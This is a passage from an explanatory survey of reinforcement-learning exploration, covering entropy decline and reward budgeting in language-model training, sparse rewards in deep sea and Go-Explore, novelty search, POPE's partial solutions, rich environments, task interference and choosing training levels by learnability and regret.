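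They also warn that the familiar pattern, in which accuracy levels off as entropy drops, comes partly from averaging. The pattern is clear in the average of 12 runs of a smaller model, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, but entropy follows quite different paths under different training methods.

### Sharpness and reward budgeting

Jia and colleagues look instead at how strongly training favours high-reward answers over low-reward ones. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward. The odds of a better answer over a worse one therefore grow by a factor of e^κ, where

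κ = (r⁺ − r⁻)/β

and r⁺ and r⁻ are the two rewards. They call κ the sharpness factor. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.001, κ is 1,000 and the factor is about 10⁴³⁴. This describes where the objective points, and actual training may never get close.

When they trained with κ set to 5,000, 2,000 and 200, higher values brought an earlier plateau. But lower values also ended with lower accuracy, so making every update gentler does not solve the problem. (They changed the reward scale and the penalty together, which makes it hard to say which mattered.)

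Reward budgeting makes the pressure depend on how hard the prompt is for the current model. Each prompt has a total reward of 1 to divide among its correct answers. If k of the G sampled answers are correct, each of them receives 1/k, and every answer then has the group average of 1/G subtracted. When all the answers are correct or all are wrong, training skips the prompt. The resulting advantages for a group of eight are:

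| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO: correct / wrong | Reward budgeting: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.13 / −0.13 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.02 / −0.13 |

GRPO separates right from wrong answers equally strongly whether the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Under reward budgeting, the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.14 as the prompt becomes easy. Jia and colleagues proved that, before clipping and other practical adjustments, reward budgeting maximises a different objective, one with diminishing returns as the chance of success rises. With groups of eight, a small increase in that chance adds seven times as much to the objective on a prompt the model almost never solves as on one it almost always solves.

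In the two-action example, the expected gradient at q = 0.01 would be about 0.067 instead of 0.0099. The method gives more weight to a rare success but doesn't make sampling one more likely, so 92% of groups would still contain no B and produce no update.

Jia and colleagues added reward budgeting to six training methods on two models and tested the resulting models on five sets of maths and physics problems. Average scores rose by 3.2 to 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B and by 2.9 to 5.8 points for the Llama model. The largest single gains were on competition problems, with 12.5 points on AMC23 and 10 points on AIME24 and AIME25. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, by contrast, did not consistently beat DAPO, the method they modify.

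Those large gains were measured on small tests. AIME24 has 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems, and each configuration was trained with only one seed. The Qwen scores are supposed to be averages over eight answers per problem, but every score on both AIME sets is a multiple of 1/30, which would be unlikely for such an average. The consistency of the gains across methods and models is stronger evidence than any single score.

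### Does falling entropy cause the plateau?

With reward budgeting, entropy was mostly lower than in the baseline runs but accuracy was higher, so better results don't require keeping entropy high. This doesn't contradict Cui and colleagues' equation, in which accuracy also rises as entropy falls. A run would contradict the equation only if its accuracy passed the ceiling the equation predicts, and Jia and colleagues did not calculate that ceiling.

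Even a good policy should become more certain during training. In the two-action example, entropy is zero whether the agent always chooses A or always chooses B, so entropy alone doesn't show whether the agent has succeeded.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, separate the harmless part of the decline from the rest. If a model answers correctly with probability ρ, its entropy over whole answers is

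H = h(ρ) + ρH⁺ + (1 − ρ)H⁻

where H⁺ is the entropy among its correct answers, H⁻ is the entropy among its wrong ones, and h(ρ) is at most 0.69. In their measurements, H⁻ was usually several times H⁺, as one might expect if there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose H⁺ is 20 and H⁻ is 60. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% cuts the total from about 49 to about 29, even if the model's correct answers remain exactly as varied as before.

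Huang and colleagues also found a cause of entropy decline that has nothing to do with learning. Suppose a policy with q = 0.5 moves to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance. The average q is unchanged, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. They proved that repeated sampling noise lowers expected entropy under certain conditions, and they observed the decline in models that received the same reward for every answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, less noisy advantage estimates slowed the fall in entropy, although the runs eventually reached similar training rewards.

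Losing answers matters to the feedback loop only when those answers might have led to something better. Huang and colleagues therefore tried a penalty that applies only to changes in the relative proportions of correct answers, leaving the model free to abandon wrong ones. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it preserved the variety of correct answers and allowed higher accuracy than a standard penalty of similar strength. Models trained with no penalty did well on problems like those in training, but they solved far fewer problems on the much harder Apex2025 set, even with many attempts at each.

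## Better solutions that exploration does not reach

A policy can keep its entropy high and still miss a better solution, because reaching it may take a long run of unusual actions. How hard that solution is to find depends on the rewards along the way. A sparse reward gives no signal until the agent has done nearly everything right, and a deceptive reward leads the agent away from the best solution.

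*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) illustrates sparse and misleading rewards with a household robot that has to find a coffee machine. If the robot earns a reward only on arrival, the reward is sparse. If it earns more for being closer to the machine, it gets feedback at every step but may end up in a dead end near the machine.

### The deep sea problem

Deep sea is a small test problem that combines the two difficulties. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. On a 20 × 20 grid, it reaches a chest in the bottom right corner only if it goes right at all 20 steps. The action that moves it right varies from cell to cell, so the agent cannot succeed by repeating one action. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which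 the chest gives a reward of 1 and each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/20, or 0.0005. Always going right therefore returns 0.99, compared with 0 for always going left.

A policy that picks directions at random reaches the chest with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. In nearly all the other episodes, the only thing it can learn is that moving right costs something. If the policy goes right with probability p at every step, its expected return is

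J(p) = p²⁰ − 0.01p

The slope is 20p¹⁹ − 0.01, which is negative whenever p is below about 0.67. At p = 0.5, the pull away from the chest is about 260 times as strong as the pull towards it. An agent that starts there reaches the local optimum of going left every time, even with exact gradients.

Without the penalty, the return would be p²⁰, which slopes up towards the chest from any p above zero. The agent would be on a plateau, where a batch of episodes that all missed the chest would leave the policy unchanged. It would keep its one-in-a-million chance of reaching the chest, whereas training with the penalty reduces that chance.

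Random noise on single actions helps little. Once the agent prefers left, an ε-greedy scheme with ε = 0.1 produces 20 consecutive moves to the right about once in 10²⁶ episodes. The noise is independent at each step, so an agent that has just gone right several times is no more likely to go right again.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) calls the alternative deep exploration, in which the agent accepts several steps that bring neither reward nor information because they lead to a place where it can learn something. In the paper's version, the chest is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb, and the agent knows the layout but not which action moves it right in each cell. An optimistic agent assumes there is treasure until it has looked, so it goes right wherever it knows how and guesses elsewhere. Every episode teaches it the correct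 action in at least one more cell on the route, and it needs at most 20 episodes.

An agent can also draw a random guess about the value of every action, consistent with the evidence so far, and follow it for a whole episode. About half of these guesses include treasure, so the agent needs at most about 40 episodes on average. An agent that looks only for immediate information fails, because once it knows which action goes right in the first cell, repeating that action brings a penalty and no new information on that step.

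These counts depend on the agent being given the rules of the game, but the advantage carries over to neural networks that aren't given them. The 2019 paper tested three algorithms on grids of up to 50 × 50. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which keeps several value estimates and follows one of them for a whole episode, performed well as the grids grew.

### Searching for novelty instead of reward

Deep exploration still looks for reward. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that some problems are easier to solve if the search ignores the goal. They used evolutionary search, which keeps a population of neural networks and repeatedly makes altered copies of the highest-scoring ones. It can also get stuck at local optima, even though it does not compute a gradient.

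They first argue that a score for closeness to the goal may not reward the steps that lead there. To escape a Chinese finger trap, for example, you have to push your fingers further in before you can pull them out. They add that the designers of an ambitious task usually cannot identify these steps in advance, and so cannot reward them. If both claims are true, a better search algorithm may not help, because it would still be following a misleading score.

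Lehman and Stanley propose rewarding any behaviour that differs from what the search has already produced, since any new behaviour might be a step towards the goal. This would amount to trying everything if the number of behaviours were unlimited, so they assume that the environment allows a manageable number of meaningfully different ones. For example, countless networks will drive a robot into the same corner, and after the first few, doing so is no longer new. They also assume that simple behaviours tend to come first, because the networks start small and grow. Once a simulated walker has fallen over in all the easy ways, it has to stay upright for a while to do something new.

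In one experiment, a simulated robot had to get through a maze with dead ends close to the goal. One search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, while the other, novelty search, rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots, past and present, had finished. Rewarding closeness solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39. Selecting the networks that controlled the robots at random solved it in 4, so rewarding closeness worked no better than random selection. In an easier maze both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials (18,274 against 56,334 on average). In a two-legged walking task, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for those selected for distance.

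The result depends on how the researchers describe behaviour. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Describing robots by their final position works well in a maze, where the goal is itself a position, but for many tasks it is less obvious which differences in behaviour should count.

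The main objection is that novelty alone gives too little direction when many behaviours are possible. Lehman and Stanley found this themselves when they removed two of the maze's outer walls. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search can lose its advantage over ordinary selection in other tasks with very large solution spaces.

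They reply that a large space is not always a problem. When they described each run by 200 positions instead of one, which allows vastly more distinct behaviours, novelty search did about as well as before. The open maze was hard because it offered endless novelty unrelated to getting through it. They also point out that rewarding closeness to the goal solved the open maze in only 2 of 100 runs. This shows that closeness was no better a guide, but it does not show that novelty search works well there.

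A more practical reply is to restrict which novelties count. In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, Lehman and Stanley (2010) let only networks that met a minimum requirement reproduce. In two maze experiments, this found solutions more consistently than rewarding novelty or closeness to the goal alone. Researchers can also reward novelty and performance together, or use novelty to find a rough solution and then improve it with the ordinary score. All three methods reintroduce some of the designers' knowledge of the goal, so they support a more modest claim than the title *Abandoning Objectives* makes.

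### Returning before exploring

Curiosity rewards apply a similar idea in reinforcement learning by giving the agent a bonus for reaching states it has rarely visited. In 2019, the best methods of this kind still struggled with the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Montezuma's Revenge requires hundreds of precise moves between rewards. Pitfall has only 32 positive rewards across 255 rooms, and many actions lose points, so ordinary agents learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start. The same thing happens in deep sea, where small penalties lead the agent to stop exploring.

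Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, suggested two reasons why curiosity was not enough. The first is detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising area. For example, an agent might explore half of one maze, then happen to enter another and explore all of it. By then it has used up the bonuses on the way back to the first maze, and its network may have forgotten the route, so nothing draws it back to the unexplored half.

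The second is derailment, in which the agent's exploratory noise stops it from returning to a promising place. If a route takes 100 exact actions and noise has a 5% chance of spoiling each one, the agent completes the route only about 0.6% of the time. With less noise, it would arrive more often but explore less once there.

Go-Explore separates returning to a known situation from exploring beyond it. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the actions that led to each, treating similar-looking screens as one situation. It picks a situation from the archive, returns to it without taking random actions, and only then explores randomly. It adds new situations to the archive and replaces a stored sequence of actions when it finds a better one. The simplest way to return is to reload a saved state of the simulator. Exploring this way produces fixed sequences of actions that may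 fail if anything changes, so a second phase uses the best sequences as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with randomness.

With no game-specific knowledge, the 2020 version scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 11,618. On Pitfall it scored 6,954, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same test conditions and the human average was 6,463. When the archive also recorded details such as the player's room and position, the scores rose to about 1.7 million and 103,000. The 2020 version beat the average human score on all 11 of the hard games tested.

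These comparisons do not isolate the two diagnoses, because the earlier methods generally could not reload a saved state during training. A robotics experiment comes closer. A simulated arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only if it succeeded. A curiosity-based agent that grouped situations the same way as Go-Explore never earned a reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. It did not even learn to grasp reliably, although it received bonuses for touching the object. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to derailment. But that agent could not reload saved states either, so the experiment is evidence that reliable return helps, but not of how much the benefit depends on the simulator. The same paper also describes a version that returns by using a trained policy instead of reloading.

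### Hard problems for language models

A language model faces a sparse reward when it rarely solves a problem. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the problem contributes nothing to the update.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected maths problems that the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, then tried several common remedies. An entropy bonus made the model's choice of words increasingly random without helping it solve more problems. Loosening GRPO's limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability also increased entropy and did no better. Rewarding the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which is meant to encourage variety, made results worse. This reward cannot help when every attempt fails, and it weakens the signal from the rare success.

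Adding easier problems, in the hope that skills learned on them would carry over to the hard ones, also backfired. Training concentrated on the problems that were already producing rewards, and progress on the hard ones levelled off early. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which improvement on one task holds back another that shares the same network. Even when they paired a single hard problem with an unrelated easy one, the model learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone.

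The paper's own method, POPE, gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution and tells it to continue. POPE uses the shortest opening from which the original model can succeed at least once. Half of the training prompts include this opening, and the other half present the same problems without it. Training rewards the model's own continuation and never teaches it to copy the human text.

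The table shows how often the models solved the hard training problems without help. The mixed runs used equal numbers of hard and easy problems.

| Training | Success rate per attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard and easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| Hard problems with partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard problems with partial solutions, and easy problems | 14.3% | 38.9% |

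Ordinary training on the hard problems accounts for most of the gain. It could make progress because the original model was right about once in 175 attempts when Qu and colleagues tested it again. At that rate, about 4% of groups of eight answers would contain a correct one for training to reinforce. Partial solutions helped most when the training set also included easy problems. They also improved results on HMMT 2025, a competition outside the training set, where the success rate per attempt was 37.8% after training with partial solutions and 31.0% after training on the hard problems alone.

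POPE works much like starting some episodes of the two-step task after B. The model learns to finish from a promising position, and then it only has to find its own way there. Qu and colleagues think that learning with help carries over to problems without help because the model often restates the supplied steps in its own words, which brings it to points it could also reach unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the supplied steps. It then did better on problems with help and worse on the same problems without it, as their explanation predicts.

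Training the model to imitate complete human solutions was much less effective, with a success rate of only 2.0% per attempt. This may be because the human solutions were written in a very different style from the model's own reasoning. POPE still needs someone to supply a solution, so it cannot help with a problem that nobody has solved.

### Does training find solutions beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new solutions or only makes it more likely to produce those it already had. Yue and colleagues began the dispute in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more with enough attempts.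 Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly made existing solutions more likely, and that the models lost some others.

An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem half the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 99% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 49.5% and the base model's is 26%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only the first.

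Huang and colleagues' Apex2025 results for models trained without a penalty also suggest that training can make a model lose useful solutions. But tests that allow many attempts can overstate a base model's ability. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in coding, where they rarely pass the tests and where Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern.

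Qu and colleagues, however, found large gains on problems that the base model had failed 128 times. Partial solutions bring in outside information, so the relevant run is the one without them. That run raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 7.4% to 32.9% on the hard set and from 53.0% to 63.8% on HMMT 2025. This is hard to explain if training only makes the model more consistent on problems it could already solve easily. But the base model sometimes solved the hard problems, and 16 attempts are too few to show whether it would catch up to the trained model if given hundreds. Other researchers report that after much longer training with periodic resets, trained models can stay ahead even with many attempts.

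Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new solution. A softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability, so in principle the base model could produce any solution that training finds. But if a solution needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete the solution 12% of the time. The base model already got each step right often, but a few hundred sampled answers would probably not have included a complete solution.

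## How richer environments change the solutions found

POPE makes a hard solution easier to reach by changing the problems the model trains on. Heess, TB and colleagues had made a similar proposal for whole environments in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), where they argued that a simple reward can produce complex and robust behaviour if the environment is rich and diverse enough.

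A rich environment can vary between episodes, so that the agent meets a different course or starts in a different pose each time. A strategy that works in only one setting then earns less reward on average, which lowers its peak in the landscape. A rich environment can also include tasks that range from easy to hard. An agent that earns nothing on the hard tasks can still earn something on the easy ones, which gives training a slope to follow where there would otherwise be a plateau.

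Finally, the environment can contain more objects or possible interactions. These can create a path of small improvements from a poor strategy to a better one, as a reward of 1.5 for mixing A and B did in the two-step task. But they can also create traps, like the reappearing targets in CoastRunners. The effect of objects alone is hard to measure, because experiments that add them often change something else too. In simulated hide-and-seek, for example, the agents can move boxes, but they also compete with one another.

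Most of the evidence is about environments that vary in their conditions and difficulty. The argument that such environments lead to better solutions has three premises: narrow strategies fail when conditions vary, easy cases provide reward before the agent can solve hard ones, and skills learned on easy cases carry over to hard ones.

### Variation in the two-step task

Suppose that choosing A twice pays nothing in a share w of episodes, and the agent cannot tell which episodes these are. With a single probability p of choosing A, the expected return is

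J(p) = (1 − w)p² + 2(1 − p)²

The boundary between the two basins moves from 2/3 to 2/(3 − w). At w = 0.5 it is 0.8, so the basin of "always A" shrinks from a third of the starting points to a fifth. An agent that starts at p = 0.7 now learns to choose B, but one that starts at 0.9 still learns "always A", which remains a local optimum for every w below 1.

This benefit disappears if the agent can recognise the altered episodes and has a separate probability for them. It then learns to choose B in the altered episodes, while the boundary in the ordinary ones stays at 2/3. Variation therefore works against a narrow strategy only if the agent has to use the same behaviour in many settings. A large network may be able to memorise a separate response for each setting.

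### How many settings are enough

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how much variation it takes to prevent this. They built Procgen, 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. For each game, they trained PPO agents for 200 million timesteps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on the full range of levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

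An agent can have such a gap even if it has found the best policy for its training levels, so training scores are better evidence about local optima. In many of the games, past a certain number of levels, adding more raised the training score as well. A policy that does well on 100,000 randomly generated levels should do about as well on 1,000 of them. If it scores higher on those 1,000 than an agent trained only on them, that agent has missed a better policy that its network could express.

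All the agents trained for the same number of timesteps, so the second agent may have been learning slowly. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the higher training scores to an implicit curriculum in the larger sets of levels, but they did not test this explanation. Difficulty varies widely between levels, so adding levels may also provide more of intermediate difficulty.

The variety also made training harder. A small network often used for Atari games learned almost nothing. Rainbow, a value-based method, learned little of use until the researchers averaged its gradients over eight parallel workers.

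### Learning on obstacle courses

Heess and colleagues used three simulated bodies. The planar walker has two legs and six motorised joints and moves only in a vertical plane. The quadruped has eight motorised joints and the humanoid has 21. A program generated a new course for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, walls, platforms or uneven ground. The policy received the height of the ground ahead and readings from the body.

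The reward was mainly for forward speed. For the quadruped it was

r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²

where v is the forward speed, n runs from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques. None of the bodies earned anything extra for jumping, crouching or turning. Even so, the planar walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, and it did so consistently across random seeds. The quadruped learned to climb over some obstacles and walk around others.

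The reward function may also have helped produce these gaits. The planar walker lost 10 points per timestep whenever its torso was less than 0.3 metres above its feet, which cancelled out the reward for moving at one metre per second. Moving on its back, as the half-cheetah did, would have earned much less reward even on flat ground.

Heess and colleagues trained planar walkers and quadrupeds on either flat ground or hurdles. They then changed the friction, slope, surface or joint strength without giving the policy any information about the change. The policies trained on hurdles did notably better in some of these tests. This supports the idea that narrow strategies fail when conditions vary. It is weaker evidence about local optima, because a fragile gait may still be the best one for the flat ground where the agent learned it.

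They also compared two kinds of hurdle course for the planar walker. One mixed low and high hurdles at random, while the other had hurdles that got gradually taller. The walker trained on the gradual course improved faster in tests on both low and high hurdles. This may be because a walker has to clear the early hurdles to reach the later ones. If half the hurdles are high and the walker can clear only low ones, it clears an average of one hurdle on a random course before a high one stops it. On a gradual course, it practises on all the low hurdles first. The result shows only that the walker learned faster on the gradual course, and random courses might have led to an equally good policy in the end.

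Both comparisons use what the paper calls "representative" policies and do not show how much the results varied between seeds. Humanoid runs with identical settings produced quite different gaits, and some also differed in their final returns, which Heess and colleagues take as a sign of local optima. They obtained several good humanoid policies for each terrain, but training on the rich terrain did not reliably produce them.

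### Changing the task in phases

An agent can also meet different conditions one after another instead of in the same batch. Suppose the two-step agent starts at p = 0.9 and first trains only on episodes in which choosing A twice earns no reward. The return is then 2(1 − p)², which rises as p falls. With a step size of 0.01 and exact gradients, p drops below 2/3 after 31 updates, and training on the ordinary task from there leads to "always B". Training on an equal mixture of the two kinds of episode would have led to "always A", because 0.9 is above the mixture's boundary of 0.8.

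Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, temporarily widened the range of starting poses to get a simulated walker out of a local optimum. Their policy chose target angles for the joints, and it could collect a bonus for not falling by holding constant targets that kept the body standing. They therefore trained the policy for 180,000 steps from starting poses spread over 30% of each joint's range, then returned to the usual narrow range. A fixed standing posture would presumably fail from many of the wider starts. They give no figures for how often the method worked.

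Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) found related evidence in evolutionary simulations, reported in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*. They repeatedly changed the goal while a population evolved, and each new goal shared some subproblems with the last. For example, a logic circuit might first have to detect that inputs 1 and 2 differ OR inputs 3 and 4 differ, and the next goal might replace OR with AND. In the Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals*, Kashtan says that repeatedly swapping OR and AND led to a large speed-up. In some cases, populations with changing goals reached a given goal in far fewer generations than those with a fixed goal, and the advantage was larger for harder goals.

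The researchers suggest that the changes pushed populations away from local optima and towards modular solutions, which have nearly independent parts. A circuit that compares each pair of inputs separately needs only a new final step when OR becomes AND, while a less modular circuit may need rebuilding. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. *Facilitated Variation* found that past goals prepare a population for new ones only if the two are related. These experiments used evolving populations rather than policy gradients, so they support the general idea more than any particular method of training a policy.

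### When easy cases help with hard ones

Heess and colleagues note that their method works only if the walker sometimes clears an obstacle by chance, which would almost never happen if every hurdle were very tall. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied this situation in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph, from the centre to a given node at the end of a branch.

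On graphs with 10 branches of 10 nodes each, the model never produced a correct answer during training. Three methods intended for sparse rewards also failed. Two of them score the intermediate steps by how often the task can be completed from there, which is no help when every attempt fails. Prakash and Buvanesh then kept the ordinary learning rule and added easier graphs, with equal numbers of each type:

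| Graphs added to the hard ones | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes |
| All three easier types | Yes |

When the easier graphs had two branches, the model often explored two branches and then answered, even on graphs with ten. When the easier graphs had short branches, it looked up the answer directly and did not learn to backtrack. In both cases its training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because it solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. The easy graphs had supplied a first reward signal, which led the model to a narrow strategy. A thorough search would have solved both kinds of graph, but the model never searched thoroughly on a hard graph, so training could not reinforce it.

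Solving the graphs with five branches of five nodes required a search procedure that also works on larger graphs. A model trained only on these graphs solved about 65% of the hard graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every available level of difficulty, because it is often unclear in advance which level will help. Their evidence comes from one small model on one task, and the task suits this approach unusually well because the same procedure works on graphs of every size.

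*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that language models can learn to solve coding problems they previously could not, but that the improvement is sudden and may come only after hundreds or even thousands of training steps per problem. It finds that the mixture of problems, their difficulty and an initial stage with denser rewards can determine whether training succeeds. A short run without progress is therefore weak evidence that a mixture doesn't work.

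### Tasks that interfere with one another

Easy problems had the opposite effect in the maths experiments by Qu and colleagues, who attributed this to ray interference. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analysed this problem in *Ray Interference* using a small example. An agent sees one of two contexts and must choose the action that matches it. The policy has separate parameters for each context and one shared parameter, which favours the same action in both. Raising the probability of the correct action in one context therefore tends to lower the probability of the correct action in the other.

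Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two contexts, and let u = J(1 − J) for each. Under exact gradients with small steps, they change at the rates

dJ₁/dt = 2u₁² − u₁u₂

dJ₂/dt = 2u₂² − u₁u₂

If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, J₁ rises at a rate of 0.10 while J₂ falls at a rate of 0.006. The agent learns the first context almost completely before it makes much progress on the second. By then, it rarely chooses correctly in the second context, so it is on a plateau near a saddle point.

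The problem arises because the contexts share a parameter and the agent's behaviour determines how much it learns. With eight contexts, the agent usually learned a few at first and the rest one at a time, with each plateau much longer than the one before. The problem went away when Schaul and colleagues trained a separate network for each context, and also when they had the agent choose its actions uniformly at random while collecting data. They warn that choosing tasks by recent progress, as some automatic curricula do, can make the imbalance worse. They add that many complex tasks show no such plateaus, perhaps because the tasks help one another or because common training techniques reduce the interference.

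Qu and colleagues found that a richer training set made a model better at ordinary competition problems but worse at the ones hardest for it. Adding about 1,000 easy problems to the 256 hard ones lowered the success rate on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%, but raised it on AIME 2025, an easier competition, from 49.6% to 61.9%.

Some of the drop may be due to dilution rather than interference. Hard problems made up only about a fifth of the larger set, so in a run of the same length the model would have practised each one less often. The experiment that paired a single hard problem with an unrelated easy one is clearer evidence of interference. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of adding a closely related easy problem. According to the text, it slightly sped up learning on the hard problem, but according to a figure caption, learning took many more steps than with the hard problem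 alone.

Interference also occurs when problems are not divided into easy and hard. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that as language models learned to solve some problems, they became less likely to produce correct solutions to others. The amount of interference from one point in training to another correlated strongly with the drop in the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. This is consistent with interference causing the drop, but both could have a common cause, such as falling entropy.

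### What variation can cost

Variation can also work against the better strategy. Suppose choosing A twice always pays 1, but choosing B twice pays nothing in a share v of episodes, and the agent cannot tell which episodes these are. At v = 0.5, the boundary between the basins moves down from 2/3 to 1/2, so more starting points lead to "always A". Above 0.5, "always B" earns less than 1 on average, so "always A", with its smaller but certain reward, becomes the global optimum.

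Heavy randomisation can produce cautious behaviour. A robot that cannot tell whether it is on ice or dry ground may do best by walking slowly on both. In that case, more exploration would not help, because the slow walk is already the best policy for that mixture. To do better, the robot would need information about the ground, or a memory that lets it work out the friction from its first few steps.

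Reda and colleagues measured how varying the starting pose affects a policy's score. On Walker2D, a policy trained and tested from the usual narrow range of poses scored about 2,460. When starting poses covered 30% of each joint's range, a policy trained on them scored 2,360 and the narrowly trained policy scored 640. Training on the wider range therefore made the policy much more robust with little loss in score. With the full range, the widely trained policy scored 585 and the narrowly trained one 10. On the half-cheetah, training with the full range brought no benefit, since the narrowly trained policy did slightly better from those same starts (2,118 against 2,002).

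The policy trained from wider starting poses may have scored low on Walker2D because it had become cautious, or because many of those poses are hard for any policy to recover from. The reported comparison doesn't test this policy from the usual starting poses, which would help separate the two explanations.

### Small design choices

The same paper shows that much depends on details that have little to do with how rich the environment is. Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per timestep for not falling, then tested all the policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the walker learned to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step, much like the standing humanoid. Changing one number in the reward avoided both failures, so neither would be a reason to add hurdles.

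How many timesteps the agent repeats each action for also mattered. Walker2D and the hopper learned best when they chose a new action at every step, a four-legged robot when it held each action for two steps, and the humanoid when it held each one for three or four. Reda and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Abdolhosseini, in which a simulated body was more likely to get stuck when its joints were weaker. Below a certain joint strength, it could not learn to walk. They suggest starting with strong joints and gradually weakening them, so that the agent first finds a good gait and then learns to use less force.

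These details make it harder to judge the effect of a rich environment, because a setting that suits flat ground may not suit an obstacle course. The obstacle-course results also depended on the network's design. Heess and colleagues used one part of their network for the body and another for the terrain, and it learned much faster than a single fully connected network. With a fully connected network, rich terrain might have looked much less useful.

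## Choosing and generating training environments

A level is one configuration of an environment, such as a particular maze. A program can generate endless levels, but many teach the agent nothing because it already solves them or has no chance of solving them. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every difficulty, which works when people can list the difficulties in advance. Otherwise, the training program has to estimate which levels are worth practising on.

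### Learnability and regret

If an agent solves a level with probability s, the level's learnability is

s(1 − s)

The product s(1 − s), where s is the agent's success rate, is 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 at s = 0.1 or 0.9, and at most 0.25, at s = 0.5. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) justify it as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, multiplied by the room left for improvement. The gradient in the choice between A and B, q(1 − q), has the same form.

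Learnability describes progress on one level, but not whether the skill carries over to other levels. Prakash and Buvanesh's two-branch graphs, for example, were learnable but taught a strategy that failed on the hard graphs. A level decided by a coin toss would always have the maximum learnability, even though there is nothing to learn. If a robot always reaches its goal by crawling, s = 1 and the level's learnability is 0, even if the robot could learn to run.

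An agent's regret on a level is the best return any policy could achieve there minus the agent's own return. An agent that always chooses A in the two-step task earns 1 where 2 is possible, so its regret is 1. An impossible level has a regret of 0, because no policy could do better. Regret can therefore identify a level where the agent is stuck at a local optimum, but calculating it requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown.

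High regret also doesn't mean the agent can improve. In deep sea, an agent that always goes left has a regret of 0.99, and further practice may never lead it to the chest. Sometimes no policy can remove the regret. Suppose two mazes look identical until the agent goes through one of two doors, and the goal is behind the left door in one maze and the right door in the other. The agent can only guess, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in each. A program that always picks the level with the highest regret would keep returning to these two and neglect a maze with a regret of 0.3 that the agent could learn to solve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this problem regret stagnation.

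### Evolving obstacle courses together with walkers

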